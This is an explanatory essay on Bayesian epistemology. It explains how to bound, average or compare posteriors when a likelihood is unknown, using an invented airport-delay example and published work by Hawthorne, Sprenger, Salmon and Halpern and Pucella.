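# How to assign credence to a hypothesis when the likelihood of the evidence is unknown

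## Bayes' rule and the ways a likelihood can be unknown

Bayes' rule is a theorem for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. It requires three numbers. One of them, the likelihood, is the probability that the evidence would occur if the hypothesis were true, and often nobody knows it. A doctor may not know how often a rare disease causes a rash, and a juror may not know how often a particular witness lies. Philosophers and statisticians have developed several ways to proceed without it, but they disagree about which are rational.

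Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. A credence is how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow means being 80% confident that it will rain. The prior is a person's credence in a hypothesis H before taking some evidence E into account, and the posterior is their credence in H afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of E if a given hypothesis is true. This term often confuses beginners, because in ordinary English "the likelihood of H" would mean the posterior.

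Write p for the prior in H, a for the likelihood of the evidence under H, and b for its likelihood under not-H. Now suppose a traveller is waiting at an airport gate. She thinks it 20% likely that her plane has a technical fault, so p = 0.2. Then the departure board shows a delay. She reckons that a fault would put a delay on the board with probability 0.8, and that on a busy evening the board would show one half the time anyway. So a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. (The case and its numbers are fictional.) Before she looks at the board, her credence is spread over four possibilities:

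| | Board shows a delay | Board shows no delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| No fault | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The top row is 0.2 times the probability of each outcome given a fault, and the bottom row is 0.8 times the probability of each outcome given no fault. Once she sees the delay, the right-hand column is out. Most Bayesians think she should then follow a rule named conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as a procedure: drop the credence in every excluded possibility to zero, then scale up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1. What remains is 0.16 and 0.40, or 0.56 in all. Dividing by 0.56 gives her a credence of about 0.286 in a fault. Bayes' rule in its ordinary form is the same calculation on one line:

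P(H given E) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 0.286

There is also an odds form. The odds on H are the credence in H divided by the credence in not-H, and the rule becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (a / b)

The traveller's prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio, a/b, is 1.6. Her posterior odds are therefore 0.4, which correspond to a credence of 0.4/1.4, or 0.286 again. The odds form shows that the evidence affects the answer only through the ratio. If the two likelihoods had been 0.08 and 0.05, the delay would have changed her credence by the same amount.

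The prior still matters. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, describes a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. A doctor who starts out 50% confident of illness ends up 90% confident, but one who starts at one in a thousand ends up under 1%. An extreme enough likelihood ratio, though, outweighs most priors. James Hawthorne's *Inductive Logic* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the case of a warped coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. That result is about 0.000056 times as likely if the coin is fair as it is if the coin is biased to land heads three times in four. Somebody who initially thought fairness a hundred times more plausible than that bias would end up thinking it about 0.0056 times as plausible.

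### How a likelihood goes missing

The coin is an easy case because each hypothesis states a chance of heads, from which the likelihood can be calculated. The likelihood is even easier to find when a hypothesis logically entails the evidence (a = 1) or rules it out (a = 0). Background knowledge can also supply the likelihoods for a hypothesis that isn't statistical. Hawthorne's example is a blood test for HIV that comes back positive for 99% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones. "This patient has HIV" isn't a statistical claim, but the test's error rates give a = 0.99 and b = 0.05. The posterior can't be calculated without these rates. Given them, a positive result raises the probability that a patient has HIV from 0.10 to 0.69, or from 0.001 to 0.02.

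The traveller at the gate assumed a = 0.8 for "technical fault", which is a composite hypothesis, meaning one that covers several versions, each with its own likelihood. Suppose she knows from the airline's records that a minor fault (a broken reading light) leads to a posted delay with probability 0.4, and a serious one with probability 0.9. Then a is the average of the two, weighted by how probable each version is given that there is some fault. If four faults in five are serious, a = 0.8. If four in five are minor, a = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the delay should not change her credence. If every fault is minor, a = 0.4 and the delay counts slightly against a fault. So if she doesn't know the weights, she may not know whether the delay counts for or against a fault, even though she knows the likelihood of each version.

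Or suppose a man in the queue tells her he has overheard that the plane is faulty. Laboratories have measured how often the HIV test errs, but nobody has measured how often this man does. He may be careful, or he may pass on any rumour. If he would have said the same thing whether or not the plane had a fault, his remark has a likelihood ratio of 1. When a source's reliability is unknown, a is unknown and b usually is too.

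The likelihood can also be unknown because the hypothesis concerns an agent whose aims are unknown. Let H be that the airline's staff know of a fault, and let E be their announcement that the flight is on time. They might well announce this if the airline wanted to put off rebooking its passengers, but they would not if it valued a reputation for honesty. H doesn't specify which kind of airline it is, so H alone doesn't determine the likelihood a.

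A likelihood can also be unknown because the hypothesis is a catch-all, the claim that none of the hypotheses named so far is true. The traveller has thought of faults, weather, a missing crew and congestion, but she can't easily say how probable a delay of exactly forty minutes is if the cause is something she hasn't thought of. In his rewritten version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inductive Logic*, Hawthorne writes that such likelihoods "will almost never have explicitly determinable or calculable values". Catch-alls cause trouble even for people testing a definite theory, because not-H is often a catch-all. Titelbaum's example is general relativity, which has clear implications for an experiment, though it's far from clear what to expect if the theory is false. In that case a is known but b isn't, so the ratio still can't be calculated.

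These cases overlap more than the examples suggest. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that a scientific hypothesis rarely has testable consequences on its own; it needs auxiliary hypotheses, such as a claim about how accurate an instrument is. When rival hypotheses rely on different auxiliaries, Hawthorne advises testing each hypothesis together with its auxiliary. We can do the same with the man in the queue by splitting "fault" into "fault, and he is careful" and "fault, and he repeats rumours", which turns his unknown reliability into an unknown weighting of two versions. This also works for the airline's aims, provided somebody can list them and say how an airline with each aim would behave. It doesn't work for the catch-all, because nobody can write down the versions of "something I haven't thought of". The catch-all is therefore the worst of the four cases, and unknown weights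 are a comparatively mild problem.

Sometimes a model defines a likelihood that no computer can calculate in reasonable time. This is a separate problem for numerical methods rather than for the theory of belief.

### Whether a likelihood can be unknown to a Bayesian

Some Bayesians would object to that whole list because they follow Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in treating all probabilities, including likelihoods, as personal degrees of belief. On Ramsey's 1926 account of P(E given H), a person adds H hypothetically to what she already knows and then asks herself how confident to be of E. A strict Bayesian infers that a is never unknown, though a person may not have considered it yet. The traveller's a is her own confidence in a delay, supposing the plane is faulty, rather than the true frequency with which faulty planes end up late. There may well be such a frequency, and if she doesn't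 know it, her ignorance is one of the things she should take into account in forming a.

If she can't name a figure immediately, a bet might help her find one. She could consider the most she would pay for a ticket that is worth $1 if the board shows a delay, but is refunded if the plane turns out to have no fault. If she already has credences in all four cells of the table, she can calculate the figure by dividing 0.16 by 0.2, which gives 0.8.

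This is quite a strong reply to the composite case. The missing weights are the probabilities that the fault is minor or serious, given that there is one, and she can have credences about those as about anything else. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, treats composite hypotheses this way, as weighted averages over precise ones.

But Sprenger's main concern is why, if likelihoods are personal as the strict view holds, everyone agrees that a fair die has probability 1/36 of showing two sixes in two rolls. He finds the usual explanations inadequate. One is that P(E given H) is P(E and H) divided by P(H). This is mathematically correct, but people normally judge the conditional probability directly, and the formula is undefined when P(H) is zero, as it is for any exact value of a coin's bias under a smooth prior. Another is that credences should match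 known physical chances. But the probability would be 1/36 even if the world contained no perfectly fair die, so it can't describe any actual die's chances.

In Sprenger's own explanation, supposing that the die is fair means considering only possible worlds in which it follows the probability law of a fair die, even if one knows that the real die is loaded. In those worlds the physical chance of two sixes is 1/36, and the ordinary principle that credence should follow chance applies. On his account, reasonable people therefore have no room to disagree about the likelihood.

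The argument needs H to contain a probability law, and "the plane has a fault" contains none. Supposing that the plane has a fault therefore doesn't give the traveller a definite chance of a delay. Averaging over more specific hypotheses doesn't give her a figure that others must share, either. The weights in the average depend on priors over the hypotheses within a model, and Sprenger holds that his method singles out no uniquely rational prior over these. Two travellers who reason equally well may put the probability of a delay, given a fault, at 0.4 and 0.9.

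For Hawthorne, a likelihood expresses the empirical content of a hypothesis, meaning what it implies about the things people can observe. He imagines a science in which one researcher thinks a theory makes some result very likely and its rival makes it very unlikely, while a colleague thinks the reverse. The first will count the result as strong support for the theory, and the second as strong support for the rival. He argues that this would make "a shambles of the empirical objectivity of that science", and suggests that the two researchers are arguably not discussing the same theory. On this view, the traveller may be unable to find a value for a because her hypothesis has too little content to determine one, rather than because she was lazy. Hawthorne's notation reflects this view. Ordinary likelihoods have no subscript to mark whose probability they are, but the likelihood of a catch-all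 does.

Hawthorne doesn't require exact likelihoods. Where they are vague or disputed, he represents the state of opinion by a set of probability functions and asks that they agree in direction. If one function gives a possible outcome a likelihood ratio above 1, the others should too, and the same goes for ratios below 1. The ratios should also be all close to 1 or all far from it. A traveller with a = 0.8 and one with a = 0.9 have ratios of 1.6 and 1.8, so both count the delay in favour of a fault. A traveller with a = 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and counts the same delay against a fault. Hawthorne shows that when the functions agree in direction, enough distinguishing evidence will very probably lead everyone to reject the same false hypotheses, but without that agreement, more evidence may not bring them together.

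This dispute affects what a reasoner may do with a number once she has one, but not the arithmetic. Hawthorne remarks that the rules of Bayesian logic are the same whether probabilities are personal beliefs or something more objective. The strict Bayesian seems right that a person can always suppose H and come up with a figure for E. But when people call a likelihood unknown, they usually mean that nothing in H or in their background knowledge favours 0.8 over 0.4, and being able to produce a figure does not answer that complaint. Someone who thinks a personal figure is good enough will settle on one and update as usual, while someone who thinks the figure should come from the hypothesis will worry that the posterior looks far more exact than the grounds for it.

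The traveller has four options. She can bound her posterior by working out which values are possible given what she knows about a. She can average over the possible values of a, weighted by her credences, and use the resulting number. She can keep a range of credences in a fault, one for each value of a she cannot rule out. Or she can ignore the delay and leave her credence at 0.2.

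## What can be concluded before the missing likelihood is supplied

Bounding the posterior takes fewer assumptions than the other three options, because a likelihood is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the traveller has no idea how often a technical fault leads to a posted delay, though she still thinks the board would show one half the time without a fault. Her posterior, pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), goes up whenever a goes up, so she can find its limits by trying the two extreme values of a. If a = 0, the posterior is 0. If a = 1, it is

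p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.2 and b = 0.5, this ceiling is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Whatever the true value of a, the delay can't justify more than one-third confidence in a fault. The ceiling depends heavily on how probable the evidence was without H:

| b | Largest possible likelihood ratio (1/b) | Highest possible posterior when p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
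| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The bottom row shows that evidence that was likely anyway can hardly raise credence in H but may lower it a lot. If the board would show a delay nine times in ten anyway, seeing one can raise her credence in a fault from 0.2 to at most 0.22. But it could lower her credence to 0, for instance if this airline always cancels a flight with a faulty plane and so never posts a delay for one. So someone who can't work out a for unsurprising evidence may miss evidence against H, but won't miss strong support for it. When b is 0.01, however, the posterior could be almost anything, so it is worth a lot of effort to find out more about a.

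### Using partial knowledge of the likelihood

People usually know something about a. Suppose the traveller believes that three in ten faults are of a kind that always leads to a posted delay and two in ten are of a kind that never does, but knows nothing about the other half. Then a is between 0.3 and 0.8, and her posterior is between 0.13 and 0.29. Her prior was 0.2, so she can't tell whether the delay should make her more or less confident that there is a fault.

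She can tell the direction of the update only if the whole range of a lies on one side of b. If she could narrow a to between 0.6 and 0.9, her posterior would lie between 0.23 and 0.31, and the delay would count in favour of a fault, though she couldn't say exactly how much. This check doesn't involve the prior, so two travellers with very different initial credences in a fault will agree about the direction if they agree about b and the range of a.

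She can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose she would ask for another flight if her credence in a fault reached some target t. Setting the posterior odds equal to t/(1 − t) and solving for a gives the likelihood she would need:

a = b × t/(1 − t) × (1 − p)/p

For a target of 0.25, a must be at least 0.67, and for 0.3 it must be at least 0.86. It is often easier to judge whether a exceeds 0.67 than to estimate a itself. For a target of 0.5 the formula gives 2, and since a probability can't exceed 1, no value of a would bring her to even odds. If that is her threshold, she doesn't need to estimate a. If the delay had been a rarer event, with b = 0.1, an a of 0.4 would have been enough to reach 0.5.

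Sometimes a reasoner knows the overall probability of the evidence, P(E), from a separate source. The airport might publish how often its boards show a delay on evenings like this one. P(E) is the sum of two parts, pa and (1 − p)b, and the posterior is the share that the first part makes up. It is therefore 1 minus the share of the second part:

P(H given E) = 1 − (1 − p)b / P(E)

If the published figure is 0.56, her posterior is 1 − 0.4/0.56, or 0.286, the same as in the original example. She didn't need to know a to calculate this, though a P(E) of 0.56 implies that a = 0.8. She can also use the formula to check p and b. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.5, P(E) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a published figure of 0.7 would mean that one of her numbers is wrong. But she needs an accurate figure for P(E), because her posterior is 0.11 if P(E) is 0.45 and 0.31 if it is 0.58. With a prior of 0.2, any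 error in P(E) produces an error five times as large in the implied value of a.

This method rarely helps with scientific theories, because there is seldom a separate source for P(E). The philosopher of science Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, uses the example of the Poisson bright spot, a point of light that the wave theory of light predicts at the centre of a ball's shadow. Someone who had never heard of the theory would think such a spot very improbable, but a person evaluating the theory can't simply adopt that low figure as her P(E). She has already given the theory some prior credence, and the theory entails the spot, so her P(E) must be at least as high as that prior. She also has to consider how probable the spot would be if the theory were false, so she needs the likelihoods in order to find P(E). Hawthorne makes the related point in the Stanford Encyclopedia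 of Philosophy that P(E) must lie between the smallest and largest likelihoods, but that nobody can calculate it while some alternatives remain unspecified.

### Alice's two coins

The possible likelihoods can be a few distinct values, one for each version of a composite hypothesis. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, by Halpern and Pucella, gives an example. Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads three times in four. Bob has one fair coin. Alice gives one of her coins to Zoe, and Bob gives Zoe his. Zoe picks one of the two and tosses it. Charlie knows the set-up but not which coins Alice and Zoe chose, and he sees the coin land heads. Let H be the hypothesis that Zoe tossed Alice's coin. The likelihood of heads is then b = 1/2 if H is false, and a is either 1 or 3/4 if H is true.

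One could split H into two hypotheses, one for each of Alice's coins, and add up their support. Halpern and Pucella measure support by a "weight of evidence" taken from Glenn Shafer, which is the likelihood of the observation under one hypothesis divided by the sum of its likelihoods under all the hypotheses. The likelihoods here are 1 for the double-headed coin, 3/4 for Alice's other coin and 1/2 for Bob's, so the weights are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Adding Alice's two weights gives 7/9 for H.

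That answer is suspicious. If Alice had owned only the double-headed coin, the weight for H would have been 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, which is less than 7/9. The double-headed coin makes heads more probable than any other version of H does, so the possibility that she used a less favourable coin shouldn't strengthen the case for H. Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that one of their earlier papers implicitly suggested this sum.

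The mistake is to add the likelihoods of alternative versions of H. Weights of 7/9 and 2/9 correspond to a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which comes from giving heads a "probability" of 1 + 3/4 under H. The error grows with the number of versions. If Alice had owned ten double-headed coins in ten colours, their weights would have added up to 10/10.5, or about 0.95, so a single toss would look like strong evidence for H merely because the coins differed in colour.

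The correct procedure is to run Bayes' rule separately for each coin that Alice might have handed over. If it was the double-headed coin, Charlie's posterior in H is 2p/(p + 1). If it was the other, his posterior is 3p/(p + 2). The following table compares these with the answer that comes from using 7/9:

| Prior in H | Alice gave the 3/4 coin | Alice gave the double-headed coin | Using the summed weight of 7/9 |
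| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

In both rows the summed weight gives a higher posterior than either coin would give. Charlie should instead keep the set of two posteriors, at least until he has some view about which coin Alice would choose. He can still split H, because Halpern and Pucella prove that if he then considers every way of dividing his prior between the two coins, he gets the same upper and lower bounds as from the set.

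The bounds are also simple when b has a range of its own, provided there are only two hypotheses and any value of a could go with any value of b. The highest posterior comes from pairing the highest a with the lowest b, and the lowest posterior comes from the opposite pairing. With three or more hypotheses, bounds calculated from the weights of evidence can be too wide. Halpern and Pucella give an example with three equally probable hypotheses, each of which makes an observation either 1/3 or 2/3 probable. The posterior of any one of them lies between 1/5 and 1/2, but a calculation from the highest and lowest weights gives 1/6 to 5/9. The 5/9 comes from combining the lowest weights of the two rivals, which can't occur together because each rival has its lowest weight only when the other's likelihood is high. Calculating from the likelihoods themselves gives the correct range.

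Suppose Bob also has two coins, his fair one and one that lands heads a third of the time, and that he and Alice choose independently. There are four possible pairs of coins, and with p = 0.2 Charlie's posterior after seeing heads lies between 0.27 and 0.43. If Alice and Bob have instead agreed that Zoe will get either the double-headed coin and the fair one, or the two biased coins, only two pairs are possible. Their likelihood ratios are 2 and 2.25, so the posterior lies between 0.33 and 0.36.

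Halpern and Pucella prove that splitting the hypotheses can't represent such a correlation. If Charlie splits H into Alice's two coins and not-H into Bob's two, he can divide his credence in H and his credence in not-H independently. He could put all his credence in H on Alice's double-headed coin and all his credence in not-H on Bob's biased coin, a pair that the agreement excludes. A Bayesian could include the agreement in the hypotheses and require Charlie's credence about which pair Alice and Bob chose to be the same whether Zoe tossed Alice's coin or Bob's. This gives 0.33 to 0.36 again. But the requirement is an extra constraint on the priors, and somebody has to notice that it is needed.

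Correlations like this are common where one source produces all the evidence. Halpern and Pucella mention a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. Every reading comes from the same sensor, so the robot's designer shouldn't combine one factory's error rates for one hypothesis with the other's for its rival. The traveller might have a similar problem with the departure board. Suppose a diligent clerk would post a delay with probability 0.9 if there were a fault and 0.6 if there weren't, and a lazy clerk with probabilities 0.45 and 0.3. The same clerk is on duty whether or not the plane has a fault, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for either clerk, so her posterior is about 0.27 even though she knows neither a nor b. If she treated the ranges for a and b as unrelated, she could only conclude that her posterior was between 0.16 and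 0.43.

### When the unknown belongs to the rivals

Suppose instead that the traveller knows a but has no idea of b. Her posterior then lies between pa/(pa + 1 − p) and 1, which is 0.17 to 1 if a = 0.8. The upper bound is 1 because the delay would prove a fault if nothing else could cause one. When H entails the evidence, the lower bound is p. So when a theory's definite prediction comes true, credence in the theory shouldn't fall, whatever b is. Someone who knows nothing about either likelihood can conclude only that the posterior lies between 0 and 1.

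Usually part of not-H is familiar and the rest is a catch-all. Suppose the traveller's only named alternative to a technical fault is bad weather, with a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.4. For simplicity, assume that a fault and bad weather don't occur together. The remaining 0.5 of her credence goes to the catch-all, that there is neither a fault nor bad weather. She doesn't know how probable a delay would be in that case, so call that likelihood x.

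| | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if x = 0 | Posterior if x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical fault (H) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Bad weather | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.5 | x | 0 | 0.64 |

Her credence in a fault ends up between 0.21 and 0.57. It can't fall in this example, because b is at most 0.775, when x = 1, and that is below a. Her credence in bad weather could rise or fall. The odds of a fault against bad weather were 2 to 3 before the delay and are 4 to 3 after it, whatever x is.

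Statisticians have disagreed about how serious the missing x is. *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) reproduces part of a discussion between George Barnard and L. J. Savage, a leading advocate of personal probability. Barnard argued that people should allow for hypotheses they haven't thought of, but that they then no longer have the total by which Bayes' rule divides. Without it, he thought, probabilities of hypotheses have no advantage over likelihoods. Savage answered that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else", and that in principle a person will have probabilities given "something else" too. This is the strict Bayesian's reply from the previous section, and it is least convincing here because nobody can imagine in detail what the world would be like if "something else" were true.

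The history of science does provide some guidance about the prior of the catch-all. In *Vindication*, the philosopher and physicist Shimony defends what he calls the tempering condition, which says that a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of being accepted by the end of an investigation. He first argued for the condition in a 1970 essay. As Salmon reports the essay's argument, experience shows that the hypotheses scientists seriously propose sometimes succeed, so their priors shouldn't be negligible. But experience also shows that science is difficult and frustrating, so the explicit hypotheses should have fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Salmon adds that scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had conceived of the one that eventually succeeded.

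Following this advice makes the range much wider. If the traveller had given the catch-all only 0.1, and divided the other 0.9 between fault and weather in the same 2 to 3 proportion, her posterior for a fault would have been between 0.48 and 0.57. With 0.5 on the catch-all, it is between 0.21 and 0.57. The top of the range is the same because it is her posterior if the evidence rules the catch-all out. So someone who forgets about unconceived alternatives will tend to have a posterior that is too high as well as too precise.

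Salmon thinks that nothing similar can be done for the catch-all's likelihood, which he considers utterly intractable. The catch-all covers future discoveries, some of which would make the present evidence certain, but we can't infer from this how probable the evidence is given the catch-all as a whole. To estimate that, we would have to guess the future history of science. He also thinks it is illegitimate to leave the catch-all out. Nineteenth-century physicists did so when they asked how probable a phenomenon was on the wave theory of light and on the particle theory, but not how probable it was if both were false.

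His solution is to stop asking for the posterior of a single theory. Write Bayes' rule for one named theory and again for another, and divide the first by the second. Both have the same denominator, P(E), which is the only place where the catch-all appears, so it cancels:

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

This is why the traveller's odds of 4 to 3 didn't depend on x. It also means that someone who prefers T₂ should switch to T₁ if the likelihood ratio in favour of T₁ is greater than the prior odds in favour of T₂. The traveller initially preferred weather by 3 to 2, but the delay is twice as probable given a fault, so she should switch.

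A named theory can have a missing likelihood too. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift over the year, but the best astronomers of the time couldn't detect any shift. It would have been too small to see if the stars were immensely far away, but there was no reasonable way to say how probable that was. Salmon's advice, like Hawthorne's on auxiliary hypotheses, is to add the great distance to the theory. The combined theory makes the observation certain, but its prior was low because such distances seemed incredible. In the terms used earlier, if the distances have probability 0.1 given Copernicus's theory, then a is at least 0.1. Salmon (1990) points out in *The Appraisal of Theories* that Tycho Brahe's system needed no such addition. It kept the Earth at rest while the other planets circled the Sun, and it made both the missing shift and the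 observed phases of Venus certain. Salmon considers it clearly the best theory available until Newton. So the comparison can favour a theory that later turns out to be false, even when properly applied.

Salmon acknowledges that his formula compares theories and doesn't evaluate any of them individually. It sets an upper limit on a hypothesis's posterior but no lower limit. If H is ahead of a rival by 4 to 3, its posterior can't be more than 4/7, which is the traveller's 0.57. If her likelihoods for fault and weather had both been a tenth as large, 0.08 and 0.04, the odds between the two would still be 4 to 3, but her posterior in a fault could be as low as 0.03. To decide whether to board the plane, she needs to know how probable a fault is, not just that it is somewhat more probable than bad weather.

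Salmon's history includes a case of this kind. In 1831 the optician David Brewster agreed that the wave theory of light explained and predicted far more than any alternative, but he still thought it false. One of his reasons was his own discovery that a gas can block light of one precise colour while letting through light of almost the same colour. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could make this at all probable. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong, and such absorption lines later contributed to the overthrow of classical physics. A comparison of the two named theories would have favoured the wave theory and missed the sign of trouble, which was that both likelihoods were tiny. Two tiny likelihoods don't prove that the truth lies elsewhere, since the catch-all might make the evidence improbable too, but they are a good reason to look for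 new hypotheses.

When someone finds a new hypothesis, its credence comes out of the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors add to the list of explicit explanations for a patient's symptoms. Suppose the traveller now thinks of a missing crew, moves 0.1 of the catch-all's 0.5 to that hypothesis, and gives it a likelihood of 0.9. Her range for a fault shrinks from 0.21–0.57 to 0.21–0.43, and the odds of fault to weather remain 4 to 3. The 0.1 should be the credence she would have given a missing crew before she saw the board. She may find this hard to judge, because the delay made her think of it.

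## Filling the gap with an average over possible likelihoods

Bounds are safe, but they are often too wide to be useful. If the traveller knows nothing about a, her credence in a fault may end up anywhere between 0 and 0.33. Most Bayesians would tell her to replace the unknown likelihood with a weighted average of the values it might have. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the versions of H, so that exactly one of them is true if H is true.
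2. Give each version a weight, which is one's credence in that version on the supposition that H is true. The weights must add up to 1.
3. Multiply the likelihood of the evidence under each version by that version's weight, and add up the results. The total is a.
4. Put this a into Bayes' rule, once.

If the versions have likelihoods a₁ to aₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, then

a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

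Statisticians call the total a marginal likelihood. If the versions form a continuum, as the possible biases of a coin do, the sum becomes an integral. The same steps give b when not-H has several versions.

The traveller's 0.8 for a delay given a fault was an average of this kind, over minor and serious faults. The method also works when the airline's aims are unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff announce the flight is on time, and let H again be that they know of a fault, with a prior of 0.2. The traveller thinks an honest airline that knew of a fault would make this announcement with probability 0.05, and one that wanted to put off rebooking its passengers would make it with probability 0.9. She gives the two kinds of airline weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the staff knew of no fault, either kind would make the announcement with probability 0.8. Then a = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3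 × 0.9 = 0.305, the likelihood ratio is 0.305 / 0.8 ≈ 0.38, and her credence that the staff know of a fault falls from 0.2 to 0.09.

### The case for averaging

A reasoner who has credences in the versions but doesn't use their average will contradict herself. Suppose the traveller still thinks four faults in five are serious, which makes a = 0.8, but she uses the likelihood for serious faults, 0.9, because a fault would probably be serious. Her credence that there is a fault and the board will show a delay is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so she should be willing to pay $18 for a ticket that pays $100 in that case. But her credence in a minor fault with a delay is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016, and her credence in a serious fault with a delay is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144, so she should also be willing to sell $100 tickets on these outcomes for $1.60 and $14.40. If she buys the first ticket and sells the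 other two, the payouts cancel and she loses $2 whatever happens.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the worry that losing money is only a practical reason for having consistent credences. Some Bayesians therefore prefer to argue from accuracy, on the grounds that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, another set would be closer to the truth however things turn out. Either argument commits the traveller to 0.8 once she has her weights, but neither gives her a reason to think that four faults in five are serious.

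Averaging also produces a single posterior, which she can compare with the credence at which she would ask for another flight. After the announcement, the weight on each kind of airline changes in proportion to how probable that kind of airline made the announcement. If the staff do know of a fault, the weight on an airline that puts off rebooking rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.305, or 0.89, so they very probably work for an airline that would hide the fault.

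She should use the new weights if she hears a second announcement that the flight is on time. If each kind of airline decides afresh each time, with the same probabilities, a is now 0.80, the same as b, so the second announcement is almost no evidence and her credence stays at 0.09. If she had used the old average of 0.305 again, her credence would have dropped to 0.035, and enough repetitions would have made her practically certain that the staff knew of no fault. So she has to update the weights after each piece of evidence, rather than work out an average for each piece separately and multiply the results.

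### Two common mistakes

The possible likelihoods should be averaged before calculating the posterior, because calculating a posterior for each likelihood and averaging those can give a different answer. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the airline either always posts a delay for a faulty plane or never does, and the traveller gives each policy a weight of one half. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the average likelihood is 0.5, the same as b, so the delay should leave her credence in a fault at 0.20. Her posterior would be 0.33 if the airline always posts a delay and 0 if it never does, and averaging these would wrongly give 0.17.

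The error comes from using the old weights after the evidence is in. The board would show a delay with probability 0.6 if the airline always posts delays for faults (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) and with probability 0.4 if it never does. Seeing a delay should therefore raise her credence in the "always" policy from 0.5 to 0.6. If she averages the two posteriors with these new weights, she gets 0.20 again. With the old weights, the answer is always too low when only a is in doubt, sometimes far too low. If b were 0.01, the two posteriors would be 0.96 and 0. Their average would be 0.48, but the right answer would be 0.93.

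Averaging likelihood ratios goes wrong in a similar way when b is unknown. If a = 0.8 and b is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the two ratios are 80 and 0.81, and their average is about 40. The correct ratio is 1.6, which is 0.8 divided by 0.5, the average of b.

The other common mistake is to plug in whichever version of H fits the evidence best. Let the evidence be that a coin lands heads in 16 of 20 tosses. Let not-H be that the coin is fair, and let H be that it has some bias, which could be anything from always tails to always heads. The best-fitting bias is a 0.8 probability of heads, which makes 16 heads about 47 times as probable as a fair coin does. If we spread the weight evenly over all possible biases, each number of heads from 0 to 20 has the same probability, 1/21, and the likelihood ratio is only about 10. With a prior of 0.2 for H, the posterior is 0.92 using the best fit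 and 0.72 using the average.

The figure of 47 would be right for someone whose hypothesis, before the tosses, was a bias of exactly 0.8. But "some bias" is compatible with every result, so its probability has to be shared among all of them. Using the best fit also means that no result could count against H, because H includes a bias of almost exactly one half and so can't fit worse than a fair coin. With averaging, a result can count against H. Ten heads in 20 tosses, for example, is only 0.27 times as probable under the even weighting as it is with a fair coin.

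The two methods can even disagree about which hypothesis the evidence favors. *The Support Interval* (Wagenmakers et al., 2022) gives the example of 60 successes and 40 failures, again with an even weighting. The best-fitting success rate, 0.6, makes this result 7.5 times as probable as a rate of one half does, but the average over all rates makes it slightly less probable, with a ratio of 0.91. Yet if we assume that the rate isn't exactly one half and estimate it, the central 95% range excludes one half. This range doesn't contradict the ratio of 0.91, because the range describes how large an effect would be if it existed, whereas the ratio bears on whether it exists.

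### How much the weights matter

An even weighting can be a very strong assumption, even though it looks harmless for a coin. Suppose a fire engine drives up to the plane, which the traveller thinks would happen one time in a hundred if there were no fault, so b = 0.01. She has no idea how often a fault would bring out a fire engine. She could spread her weight evenly over all values of a from 0 to 1. Or, if she doesn't even know the order of magnitude of a, she could give the range from 0.01 to 0.1 as much weight as the range from 0.1 to 1, and so on down. This weighting is uniform in the logarithm of a, and she has to choose the smallest value of a to include.

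| How she spreads the weight | Weight on a above 0.1 | Average a | Posterior if b = 0.01 | Posterior if b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over a, from 0 to 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Evenly over the logarithm of a, from one in a million to 1 | 17% | 0.072 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Evenly over the logarithm of a, from one in a trillion to 1 | 8% | 0.036 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Each row could be taken to represent "no idea", but the posterior after the fire engine ranges from 0.48 to 0.93. For evidence as common as a posted delay (the last column), one row leaves her credence unchanged and the others nearly eliminate the possibility of a fault. The logarithmic weighting also has no natural lower limit. If she extended it down to roughly one in 10⁴³, the average a would be 0.01 and the fire engine would no longer count in favour of a fault. She can't extend it all the way to zero, because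 equal weights on infinitely many powers of ten can't add up to 1.

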